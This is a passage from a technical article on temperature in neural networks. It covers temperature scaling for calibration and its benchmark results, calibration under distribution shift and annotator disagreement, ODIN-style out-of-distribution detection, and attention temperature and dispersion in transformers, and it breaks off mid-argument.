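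That is the right answer if the classifier never makes mistakes. Mattei and Loureiro note that, more often, the calibration set is too small. A classifier with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of making no errors on 20 examples, but less than a 1% chance on 100. If a small set happens to contain no errors, the fit would make an overconfident classifier even more overconfident.

One remedy is to require T to be at least 1, so that calibration can never raise confidence, but this also prevents it from correcting an underconfident classifier. Another is Laplace smoothing, which adds a small amount of imaginary data so that no estimated error rate is exactly zero.

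### Matching confidence to accuracy instead

NLL isn't the only possible target. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, choose the T at which average confidence equals accuracy on the calibration set:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_k\, p_k(x_i; T) = \text{accuracy}$$

The left-hand side falls steadily from 1 towards 1/K as T rises, and the right-hand side doesn't depend on T, so there is exactly one solution as long as the accuracy is above 1/K and below 1. With no errors, this method also sends T to zero. In the cat-or-dog example, overall accuracy is 0.80, and the method gives T = 2.06 instead of 1.98. The confidences become 0.725 and 0.875, and the ECE is again about 0.025.

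The two methods are just as close on real networks. Clarté and colleagues compared them on eight combinations of image data and network:

| Data and network | T from NLL | T from expectation consistency | ECE before | ECE, NLL | ECE, expectation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 7.9% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 10.2% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
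| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 2.14 | 2.28 | 19.9% | 5.3% | 4.8% |

Expectation consistency was never worse on ECE in the eight comparisons, but its largest advantage was half a percentage point.

Clarté and colleagues found a bigger difference with artificial data. Minimising NLL over T amounts to assuming that the labels follow a softmax of the logits at some temperature. They broke this assumption by generating labels that were coin flips in a middle region and certain everywhere else. The two methods' temperatures then differed by up to about 30%, and expectation consistency gave the lower ECE. On real images the methods agree closely, though why is an open question, so the choice between them matters little for image classifiers.

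### The 2017 experiment

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 19 combinations of dataset and network, 15 with images and four with text. They fitted each correction on held-out data (5,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 25,000 for ImageNet) and measured ECE on separate test data using 15 equal-width bins.

Some of the competing methods were more flexible versions of temperature scaling. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and its own added constant, and matrix scaling, described above, lets every new logit depend on all the old ones. Others relied on bins. Histogram binning, the simplest, replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin. Here are some of the results:

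| Data and network | Uncalibrated | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% | 2.66% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% | 2.23% | did not converge | 4.36% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 1.00% | 0.58% |
| Stanford Cars, ResNet-50 | 4.30% | 2.35% | 2.37% | 10.50% | 1.74% |
| Reuters news, 3-layer network | 0.85% | 0.91% | 0.66% | 1.58% | 1.75% |

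Temperature scaling cut the ECE of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 by more than 90%. It had the lowest ECE on ten of the 15 image tasks, and binning or vector scaling did better on the other five, usually by a small margin. Guo and colleagues therefore overstate the result slightly when they write that it beat every other method on the image tasks.

Temperature scaling raised the ECE on only one dataset, Reuters, from 0.85% to 0.91%. That network was already well calibrated. With only 2,189 articles in the test set, chance alone would typically move the measured accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points, so a change of 0.06 is little evidence that calibration got worse. The NLL on the same articles fell slightly.

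### Why one parameter beat ten thousand

Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so its best fit on the calibration set can't have a higher NLL than temperature scaling's. But it has K(K + 1) parameters for K classes, which is 10,100 for CIFAR-100, and it overfit severely when Guo and colleagues fitted it on 5,000 images. It raised ResNet-110's error rate on new data from 27.8% to 38.8% and also increased its ECE. On CIFAR-10, where it has only 110 parameters for the same number of images, it did nearly as well as temperature scaling. For ImageNet, it would have needed about a million parameters.

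But avoiding overfitting doesn't explain why a single parameter was enough. Vector scaling allows a different multiplier for each class, yet the fitted multipliers were nearly all the same, so the result was close to temperature scaling. This suggests that most of the miscalibration in these networks came from the overall scale of the logits, as one would expect if training had inflated them.

### Can ECE be trusted?

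These results rest on ECE, which usually comes out above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias by simulating models with known true calibration error and confidences distributed like those of real image classifiers. It used a version of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging them, then takes the square root. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, which is a problem for a measure used to judge calibration methods. In one simulation, reliably detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples.

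The bias can also change which method looks best. For ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether they could use ECE to choose the right correction from temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the probabilities. Using the standard 15-bin ECE, they chose the right one for three of the ten. Using their own measure, which puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin and adjusts the number of bins to the data, they chose the right one for seven. They determined which correction was right from smooth curves fitted to the data, so the exact counts depend on how good those curves are.

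Using fewer bins reduces the noise but lets more errors cancel. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that using 15 bins underestimated the calibration error for some networks. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number of bins grows only with the cube root of the number of examples. The bound on the bias shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes eight times as much data. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a second classifier to estimate how often the first one is right, but the estimate depends on how good the second classifier is.

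ECE can also fall when the predictions get worse. Histogram binning lowered the ECE of ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 5.48% to 4.36%, but it raised the error rate from 22% to 48% and the NLL from 0.90 to 1.45. Temperature scaling did not change the error rate and lowered the NLL to 0.87.

The difference between 1.26% for temperature scaling and 1.32% for vector scaling on CIFAR-100 is too small to be meaningful. The drop from 16.53% is far too large to be an artefact of binning, and the NLL also fell, from 1.50 to 1.04.

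*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing methods on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), summed over classes. Like NLL, it depends on both calibration and how well the model tells the classes apart. A correction that uses only the model's probabilities can't add information about the input, so it can't make the model better at telling classes apart, and any improvement in the expected score must come from better calibration. If a method improves calibration by discarding information, as histogram binning does, the score penalizes the loss.

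### Matrix scaling with a penalty

The failure of matrix scaling in 2017 was a failure to control overfitting, and there are standard ways to do that. Structured matrix scaling, which Berta and colleagues introduced in 2025, fits a temperature first and then allows departures from it:

$$p = \text{softmax}\bigl((I + D + M)\,z/T + b\bigr)$$

Here I is the identity matrix, D adjusts the multiplier for each class separately, M lets each class's logit affect the others, and b adds a constant to each class. If D, M and b are all zero, this is temperature scaling. The fit minimises the NLL plus a penalty on the size of D, M and b. The penalty is stronger when there are many classes and weaker when there are many calibration examples, so the method stays close to temperature scaling unless there is enough data to justify a more complicated adjustment.

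They also give a theoretical reason to use more than a temperature. Suppose the features of each class are normally distributed and the classifier is linear. If all classes have the same spread, the ideal correction is a form of matrix scaling. If their spreads differ, it includes squares and products of the logits, which neither temperature nor matrix scaling can provide.

The table shows how much each method changed the NLL on test data, where negative numbers are improvements:

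| Method | Parameters | Tabular data, average | CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100, LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | −0.015 | −0.602 | −0.134 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | −0.005 | −0.598 | −0.266 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | K(K + 1) | +0.064 | +35.361 | +8.204 |
| Structured matrix scaling | K(K + 1), plus T | −0.021 | −0.608 | −0.273 |

For ResNet-110, temperature scaling alone achieved 99% of the improvement, but for LeNet, the structured method improved the NLL by twice as much as temperature scaling did. LeNet was less overconfident than ResNet-110, so a larger share of its miscalibration may have come from differences between classes, which a single temperature can't correct.

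Across the 65 tabular datasets, structured matrix scaling ranked significantly better than every other method. Temperature scaling's rank wasn't significantly different from that of no calibration, probably because most of these models had stopped training when their loss on held-out data was lowest, before they could become very overconfident.

Temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling that never changes a classifier's predictions, so matrix scaling of any kind can change them. Anyone who needs more flexibility but must keep the predictions exactly the same has to use a method other than linear rescaling.

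### A different temperature for each input

One option is to let T depend on the input. In the cat-or-dog example, using T = 2.36 for photographs with a lead of 2 and T = 1.82 for those with a lead of 4 would calibrate both groups exactly. The predicted classes, and so the accuracy, would stay the same.

Mattei and Loureiro cite several papers from 2020 onwards that use a second neural network to compute the temperature, under names such as parameterised or sample-dependent temperature scaling. The frozen classifier computes the logits, the second network outputs a T for each input, and training on held-out data adjusts only the second network.

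The drawback is that step 3 of the procedure loses its guarantees. The loss is generally no longer convex in the parameters being fitted, and a network with many weights can overfit a small calibration set, as matrix scaling did. The second network also needs the right kind of training examples. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that versions meant for unfamiliar inputs often need to be trained on extra data from other sources or on artificially altered images.

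A simpler way to gain flexibility without changing predictions is ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes three sets of probabilities:

$$p = w_1\,p_T + w_2\,p_1 + w_3\,\frac{1}{K}$$

Here $p_T$ are the probabilities at the fitted temperature, $p_1$ are the original ones, and the weights are non-negative and add to one. Each part either keeps the order of the classes or gives them all the same probability, so the mixture keeps the order too. The mixture has only three free parameters, including $T$.

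### How temperature scaling ranks now

*CalArena* is the largest comparison so far, with 1,791 combinations of dataset and model. For problems with more than two classes, Berta and colleagues tested 19 methods on two collections of tabular data and one of images. Structured matrix scaling came first on average across the three collections, followed by a penalised version of vector scaling and then ordinary vector scaling. Two methods that correct each class separately came next, so temperature scaling was sixth at best. Matrix scaling without the new penalty barely outperformed temperature scaling, despite having many more parameters.

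These rankings count how often one method beats another, not by how much, and the margins on large image networks can be tiny, as the results for ResNet-110 show. They are also based on the accuracy of all the probabilities, so the order could be different for someone who only cares about the confidence in the top class. The benchmark doesn't include methods that predict a temperature with a second network.

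Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, report a much smaller comparison in which their classifier had an ECE of 1.0%, while ten other methods, including temperature scaling, had ECEs of 4.4% to 10.2%. This is weak evidence against temperature scaling because their classifier also uses it as its last step.

The results change again with very many classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, *CalArena* left out every kind of matrix scaling because fitting a million parameters took too long. Ensemble temperature scaling beat nearly every other method on all eight networks. Plain temperature scaling did better than fitting a separate Platt correction for each class, which takes 2,000 parameters.

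## Temperature on inputs unlike the training data

Temperature scaling assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set, and in practice they often don't. Take a classifier of cats, dogs and foxes. If fog blurs a photograph of a cat, "cat" is still the right answer, and one can still ask whether confidence matches accuracy. If someone uploads a photograph of a truck, no answer is right. Calibration means nothing there, and the best the software can do is flag the photograph as unfamiliar. Engineers have used temperature for both problems, with very different values: usually below 3 for calibration, and 1,000 for spotting trucks. (Texts longer than those in the training data cause a separate problem, in the attention layers.)

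### How a fitted temperature goes out of date

The cat-or-dog classifier from the calibration example had a fitted temperature of 1.98. Suppose that fog lowers its accuracy but leaves the logits as they were:

| Lead of the top logit | Confidence at T = 1.98 | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The ECE rises from 0.025 to 0.13. Refitting on labelled foggy photographs would give T = 3.88 and an ECE of 0.02, but that temperature can't be determined from the clear photographs. The value 1.98 reflects the classifier's average overconfidence on the calibration set and does not adjust to new photographs. In a real network, fog would also shrink the logits and so lower the confidence. The old T would still be right if they shrank by the right amount, but they usually shrink too little.

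A mixture of clear and foggy photographs is even harder to calibrate. If half of them are foggy, T = 2.73 nearly calibrates the set as a whole. But when the top logit leads by 4, it gives a confidence of 0.81, which is too low for the clear photographs and too high for the foggy ones.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, gave the first large demonstration of the problem. They fitted temperatures on ordinary validation data, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five intensities each. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, replacing some of its input categories with random ones. For comparison they trained ensembles of ten networks from different random starting points. The table gives the median and the upper quartile of the ECE over the altered versions of each dataset:

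| Data | | No scaling | Temperature | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| | upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| | upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks | median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| | upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

In this paper's image tests, temperature scaling did better than no scaling at both points of the distribution, so people overstate the result when they cite it as proof that the method fails when inputs change. On the mildest distortions of CIFAR-10 it even beat the ensemble, but it fell behind as the distortions grew. This is probably because an ensemble's members tend to agree on familiar images and disagree on strange ones, which lowers the averaged confidence where it should be lower. Extra capacity doesn't explain the ensemble's advantage, since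 doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help.

On the ad data, temperature scaling did make calibration worse than leaving the model alone.

### When the old temperature helps and when it hurts

An outdated temperature seems to help if it is above 1 and hurt if it is below 1, because changes in the input usually make classifiers overconfident. A network with inflated logits gets a T above 1, which lowers its confidence on all inputs, though not enough on the changed ones. A network that is underconfident on familiar data gets a T below 1, which makes its overconfidence on changed inputs worse. This may have happened with the ad model, which saw each training example only once and so had little chance to inflate its logits.

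Results from Zhang and colleagues fit this account. They measured ECE on several kinds of unfamiliar images, before and after temperature scaling:

| Test images | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, distorted | 23.5% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-100, distorted | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 15.0% | 3.6% |
| Objects in an unseen visual style (Office-Home) | 36.5% | 15.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, distorted | 25.8% | 36.2% |

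In the last row, the network's accuracy was 24%. Underconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above the accuracy, so the fitted temperature was almost certainly below 1 and raised the confidence. The effect was larger for a network trained with focal loss, where temperature scaling raised the ECE from 15% to 48%. Focal loss holds back a network's confidence by giving less weight to examples it already gets right.

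If the classifier is already well calibrated on familiar data, the fitted T is close to 1 and does almost nothing. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found this with satellite images. They froze 16 image networks, trained a linear classifier on the features of each, and fitted T on 400 clean images. When they added artificial cloud, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34 at the third of five cloud levels. At that level, temperature scaling changed the ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for networks pretrained on everyday photographs. Both groups had an ECE below 0.04 on clean images, so temperature scaling had little to correct there.

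Lehmann and colleagues also looked for the cause in the features. They compared the features of clean and degraded images with a similarity measure that equals 1 when the geometry is unchanged. It averaged about 0.82 for the satellite-trained networks and 0.61 for the others. When the features change little, so do the logits, and confidence stays high while accuracy falls sharply. The evidence is only a correlation, and one network, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident of all.

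### Graph networks and the size of the error

Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a network, such as the accounts on a social platform, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) calculated exactly how wrong a temperature fitted before the data shifted becomes afterwards, for a simple version of these models.

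There are two equally common classes. Let t be the logit of the first minus the logit of the second. For nodes of the first class, t has a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². For the second class the mean is −m. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a node belongs to the first class are the ratio of the two bell curves at t:

$$\frac{e^{-(t-m)^2/2s^2}}{e^{-(t+m)^2/2s^2}} = e^{2mt/s^2}$$

The true probability is therefore σ(κt), where κ = 2m/s², but the classifier outputs σ(t). Calibration on the old graph makes κ equal to 1 there. On a new graph, the right temperature is 1/κ.

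Suppose m = 2 and s² = 4, which gives κ = 1. If noise in the features raises s² to 6, κ falls to 0.67 and the classifier needs T = 1.5. If instead the classes move closer together, so that m = 1 while s² stays at 4, it needs T = 2. The argument so far applies to any two-class classifier whose logits have these distributions, whether or not it uses graphs.

What is special to graphs is how m and s² change with the neighbours. Let h be the share of links that join nodes of the same class, with $h_s$ for the old graph and $h_t$ for the new one, and let ρ be the strength of the class signal in the features relative to the noise. If nodes have many neighbours, then

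$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_t - 1)\,\bigl(1 + 4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\bigr)}{(2h_s - 1)\,\bigl(1 + 4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\bigr)}$$

When ρ = 1 and 80% of links in the old graph join nodes of the same class, a new graph where only 65% do needs T = 2.3. A new graph where 90% do needs T = 0.62, because cleaner neighbourhoods make the classifier underconfident. In this model, a change of graph can therefore cause overconfidence or underconfidence, while noisier features alone can only cause overconfidence.

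Bahi then added noise to the features of five real graphs and measured the ECE:

| Graph | No scaling | T from the old data | T from estimated accuracy | T from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

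A single temperature was enough in every case, as the last column shows, but it was hard to find without labels. One temperature is enough when the shift affects all nodes about equally. If only some nodes become noisier, the nodes need different temperatures, as with the half-foggy stream.

### When people disagree about the label

The labels used to fit the temperature can also differ from the ones the classifier should match. Suppose a two-class classifier gives its top class a logit lead of 2 on blurry photographs, and 70 of every 100 people who look at such a photograph agree with it. If the dataset records only the majority's answer, the classifier is right every time, and the best-fitting temperature is zero. To match the 70% agreement, it would need T = 2.36.

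Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, tested this with two datasets that record every annotator's answer. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. ChaosNLI has 100 judgments per sentence pair on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the distribution of human answers, for three models on each of three sets of examples. The temperature from single labels was too low in all nine cases, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48.

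With the lower temperature, the Brier score against the human answers was only 0.002 to 0.003 worse for images, but 0.045 to 0.134 worse for sentences. Disagreement probably explains only part of the gap for sentences, because ChaosNLI consists of examples that people find ambiguous, which are also harder inputs. The ECE in the same experiments suggests this too. For five of the six language results, the higher temperature also gave a lower ECE, in one case 0.041 instead of 0.241. If the ECE is measured against majority labels, as it is for the images, the lower temperature was miscalibrated even against the kind of label it was fitted to.

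If each label came from one randomly chosen person, the expected NLL would be the same as against the full distribution of answers, and so would the best temperature. Majority voting, by contrast, removes the disagreement between annotators. A team that can't afford 50 labels per image could therefore use one random annotator's answer for each calibration example instead of a majority vote.

### Which remedies need data from the new domain

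Refitting T on labelled examples from the new domain is the most reliable way to correct miscalibration there, and it doesn't take many labels because T is a single parameter. Refitting corrects only the average level of confidence, so it has to be repeated whenever the inputs change again.

If unlabelled inputs from the new domain are available, the temperature can be fitted with importance weighting, which gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) lists two conditions: the same input must have the same label probabilities in both domains, and the old data must cover every kind of input that occurs in the new domain. If the new domain includes foggy photographs and the calibration set has none, the second condition fails, because weighting cannot add missing examples. Other procedures apply when the classes become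 more or less common but each class looks the same as before.

Another option is to estimate accuracy on the new inputs without using labels, then choose the T at which average confidence equals that estimate. This is expectation consistency with estimated accuracy in place of measured accuracy. Bahi's version bases the estimate on how many predictions have confidence above a threshold and how often predictions change when the graph is perturbed slightly. On simulated graphs, it roughly halved the error that remained with the old temperature. On the real graphs, it was worse than the old temperature four times out of five. For amazon-ratings, it estimated an accuracy of 0.81 when the true figure was 0.38, which led to the ECE of 0.432 in the table.

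Methods that use a second network to predict a temperature for each input don't necessarily need data from the new domain, but how well they work there depends on how closely their extra or altered training images resemble it.

Like ensembles, changes to training need no data from the new domain. Zhang and colleagues blur fine detail in some of the training images so that the network relies less on textures that vary between domains, and they adjust each training step so that calibration on familiar images doesn't get worse. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, their method gave an ECE of 9.0%, compared with 17.2% for ordinary training plus a temperature. On Office-Home, their method gave 20.4% and ordinary training plus a temperature gave 15.1%, while combining their method with a temperature gave 13.9%.

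None of these methods is reliable under severe shift. In the satellite study, ensembles of five linear classifiers helped only partly, and they worsened calibration for one network under the heaviest cloud. A Gaussian-process classifier, which uses a distribution over functions instead of a single one, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

### Very high temperatures for detecting unfamiliar inputs

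To reject unfamiliar inputs, software needs a score that is usually higher for familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) proposed using the classifier's confidence, the simplest such score. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) computed the confidence at a temperature of 1,000 instead of 1. They called their method ODIN, for out-of-distribution detector for neural networks.

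It is odd that such a flat softmax should work better. To see why, let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the top logit and the logit of class i. The confidence is

$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i e^{-\Delta_i/T}}$$

When T is much larger than the gaps, each exponential is close to $1 - \Delta_i/T + \Delta_i^2/2T^2$. Adding these up over K classes gives

$$S \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{K-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

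where

$$U_1 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq \text{top}} \Delta_i, \qquad U_2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq \text{top}} \Delta_i^2$$

U₁ is the average gap and U₂ the average squared gap. At high temperatures the score ranks inputs by U₁ − U₂/2T.

Liang and colleagues measured both terms on a network trained on CIFAR-10. U₁ helps detection because it tended to be larger for familiar images, whose top logit stood out more. U₂ equals U₁² plus the variance of the gaps, so among images with the same U₁, it measures how unevenly the other logits lie below the top one. Familiar images tended to be more uneven. For a photograph of a dog, the logit for "cat" was close to the top one and the logit for "truck" was far below. For an unfamiliar image, the logits below the top one were closer together. Since U₂ is subtracted, it lowers the scores of familiar images more, which hurts detection. Raising T shrinks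 U₂/2T without changing U₁.

In a three-class example, the top logit for a familiar photograph leads the other two by 2 and 10, and the top logit for an unfamiliar photograph leads both by 5.5. The mean gap, U₁, is 6 for the familiar photograph and 5.5 for the unfamiliar one. The mean squared gap, U₂, is 52 for the familiar photograph and 30.25 for the unfamiliar one.

| T | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, unfamiliar | U₁ − U₂/2T, familiar | U₁ − U₂/2T, unfamiliar |
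|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.992 | too crude here | too crude here |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.464 | 3.40 | 3.99 |
| 100 | 0.3466 | 0.3457 | 5.74 | 5.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.33467 | 0.33456 | 5.97 | 5.48 |

The order switches at T ≈ 16. From then on the familiar photograph scores higher, if only in the third or fourth decimal place.

Raising T from 1,000 to 10,000 would change the last two columns by less than 0.03. Liang and colleagues prove that as T grows, $T(K - 1/S)$ approaches (K − 1)U₁, so the detection error settles at a value that depends only on U₁. In their experiments, the gains mostly stopped by T = 100. Using a temperature of 1,000 is in effect an indirect way to calculate the average gap between the top logit and the others.

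With only two classes, temperature can't reorder the inputs, so it can't help detection either.

### What the input perturbations add

ODIN has a second ingredient, which people sometimes credit to temperature. Before scoring an image x, it changes every pixel by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\bigr)$$

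The change to the input raises the log of the score by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Familiar images tended to have larger gradients, so their log scores rose more. Changing the input also changes the features, which a temperature on the output does not do.

The best-known result combines the two. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, plain confidence wrongly accepted 34.7% of cropped images from TinyImageNet, and ODIN accepted 4.3%. The share due to temperature can be worked out from an appendix. When Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on cropped images from LSUN, a collection of scenes, the best ε was zero. Those settings use temperature alone, and they tried them on the other collections too. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the percentages of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted were:

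| Unfamiliar images | Plain confidence | T = 1,000 | T = 1,000 and perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| iSUN, resized | 37.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 |

Temperature accounted for most of the gains. On a wide ResNet the total gains were smaller, but more than half still came from temperature.

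These collections look quite different from CIFAR-10, and ODIN helped much less when the new images resembled the training data. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the classes in CIFAR-100 and tested it on images from the other 20. ODIN reduced the share wrongly accepted only from 84.1% to 81.1%, and the best temperature was 1. In one example, the logits for a red pepper looked much like those for an apple, which was one of the training classes. Rescaling the logits can't separate two images whose logits are nearly the same.

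They also chose T and ε with 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection, which a real system wouldn't have. Settings tuned on one collection mostly worked on the others, so the tuning probably inflated the results only a little. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) avoids the issue by using the published defaults, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014, without tuning.

### Why calibration and detection need different temperatures

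With ten classes, T = 1,000 gives nearly every image a confidence of about 0.10. The DenseNet got 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, so its ECE at that temperature would be about 0.85. These confidences still work as a detection score, even though they are useless as probabilities, because a threshold of 0.1007 can separate inputs as well as a threshold of 0.9.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only a useful ranking, not the accurate probabilities that calibration aims for. Calibration sets T by minimizing NLL on data that contains no unfamiliar inputs, so it does not optimize T for detecting them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) accordingly lists confidence at a calibrated temperature and ODIN as separate baselines. An engineer who wants both calibration and detection can apply a different temperature for each to the same logits.

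### Detection since ODIN

ODIN is now mainly a baseline. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a common benchmark, compared nearly 40 detection methods on ImageNet. Newer methods keep appearing, and many still use only the logits. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced LogitGap, whose basic score is exactly U₁, calculated without a temperature. A refined version leaves out the lowest logits, which add noise when there are many classes. In their comparison on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ODIN wrongly accepted 55.4% of unfamiliar images on average, while using the largest logit as the score lowered this to 50.1%.

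The LogitGap paper also states a theorem that its score never accepts more unfamiliar inputs than softmax confidence does once T exceeds 2(K − 1). This can't hold for every dataset if both methods must accept the same share of familiar inputs. If the labels in the three-class example are swapped, the photograph with gaps of 5.5 and 5.5 becomes the familiar one. At T = 10, well above the limit of 4, confidence then ranks the pair correctly and U₁ doesn't. The advantage of U₁ depends on how real networks behave, so it could fail on some of them.

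The energy score, another common choice, is $-T \log \sum_i e^{z_i/T}$, and lower values indicate familiar inputs. A high temperature would make this score less useful, because as T grows the score approaches a constant minus the average logit, and the LogitGap paper reports that average logits are often similar for familiar and unfamiliar images. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses T = 1 for energy and T = 1,000 for ODIN in the same experiments. *TriScore* (2026) combines energy with other signals, including whether predictions agree across altered copies of an image.

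Other detectors use the features. The Mahalanobis detector, which *Don't Collapse Your Features* favours, measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of the nearest class, adjusted for how much the features vary in each direction. *SABRE* (2026) warns that rankings of detectors depend on the evaluation setting. Under the heaviest corruption in the satellite study, rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions barely improved accuracy, and Lehmann and colleagues suggest features as a more promising signal than the logits. A training temperature can affect a detector that uses only features, because it changes the features, but a temperature on the output can't.

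## Sharper attention on longer inputs at inference time

A temperature on the output of a network comes too late to affect its features. But transformers also have a softmax in every attention layer, and all the later layers depend on its result. Lowering the temperature there might fix a common weakness: transformers that learn from short inputs often fail on longer ones, even at a task as simple as finding the largest number in a list. Such inputs are out-of-distribution only in how many items they contain. (Attention temperature is separate from the sampling temperature, which controls how random a chatbot's text is.)

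### What an attention head computes

An attention layer contains several heads that work side by side. Each head builds new activations for a position in the text from the items that the position can draw on, usually all the tokens so far. Three trained matrices do the work. One turns the features at the position into a query vector q, and the other two turn the features of each item i into a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The head then computes

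$$z_i = q \cdot k_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad y = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

The logit $z_i$ measures how well item i matches the query, $\alpha_i$ is its attention weight, and the output y is a weighted average of the values. Transformers already divide the dot product by the square root of the number of entries in a key, which acts as a fixed temperature. The logits here include that division, so T = 1 leaves the trained network unchanged.

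Some tasks require an attention head to put nearly all its weight on one item. For example, to report the largest number in a list, the head should give that number a weight close to 1, whereas to report the average it should weight all the numbers equally.

### Why the weights shrink

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that a head with bounded logits cannot stay sharp as the number of items n grows. Suppose every logit lies between m and M, and call the difference δ = M − m the spread. The numerator of any weight is at most $e^{M/T}$. The denominator has n terms, each at least $e^{m/T}$. Therefore

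$$\alpha_i \le \frac{e^{M/T}}{n\,e^{m/T}} = \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/T}$$

Swapping m and M gives the lower bound, $\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/T}$. If δ and T stay fixed as n grows, both bounds are constants divided by n, so every weight shrinks like 1/n, which is called dispersion.

Adding items doesn't change the ratio between any two existing weights, but it shrinks all of them, including the best item's, because the same total is shared among more items.

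For a realistic spread, Veličković and colleagues ran Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on a file of about 4,000 tokens of code. The spread averaged 5.69 over its heads. The best case for a head with that spread is one item at the top and all the others at the bottom. Since $e^{5.69}$ is about 296, the top item's weight at T = 1 is 296/(296 + n − 1):

| Items | Top weight at T = 1 | Top weight at T = 0.5 |
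|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| 16,384 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |

Halving the temperature squares the 296, which postpones dispersion by a long way but doesn't prevent it.

The spread ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across heads. In the best case, the top item's weight would fall below half at about 11 items for a head with the smallest spread, and at about 2.6 million for a head with the largest. So the lemma isn't enough to predict the length at which a particular model will fail.

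### From one head to a whole transformer

A network could escape the lemma if its logits grew with the length of the input. Veličković and colleagues prove that an ordinary transformer can't do this. The argument goes layer by layer:

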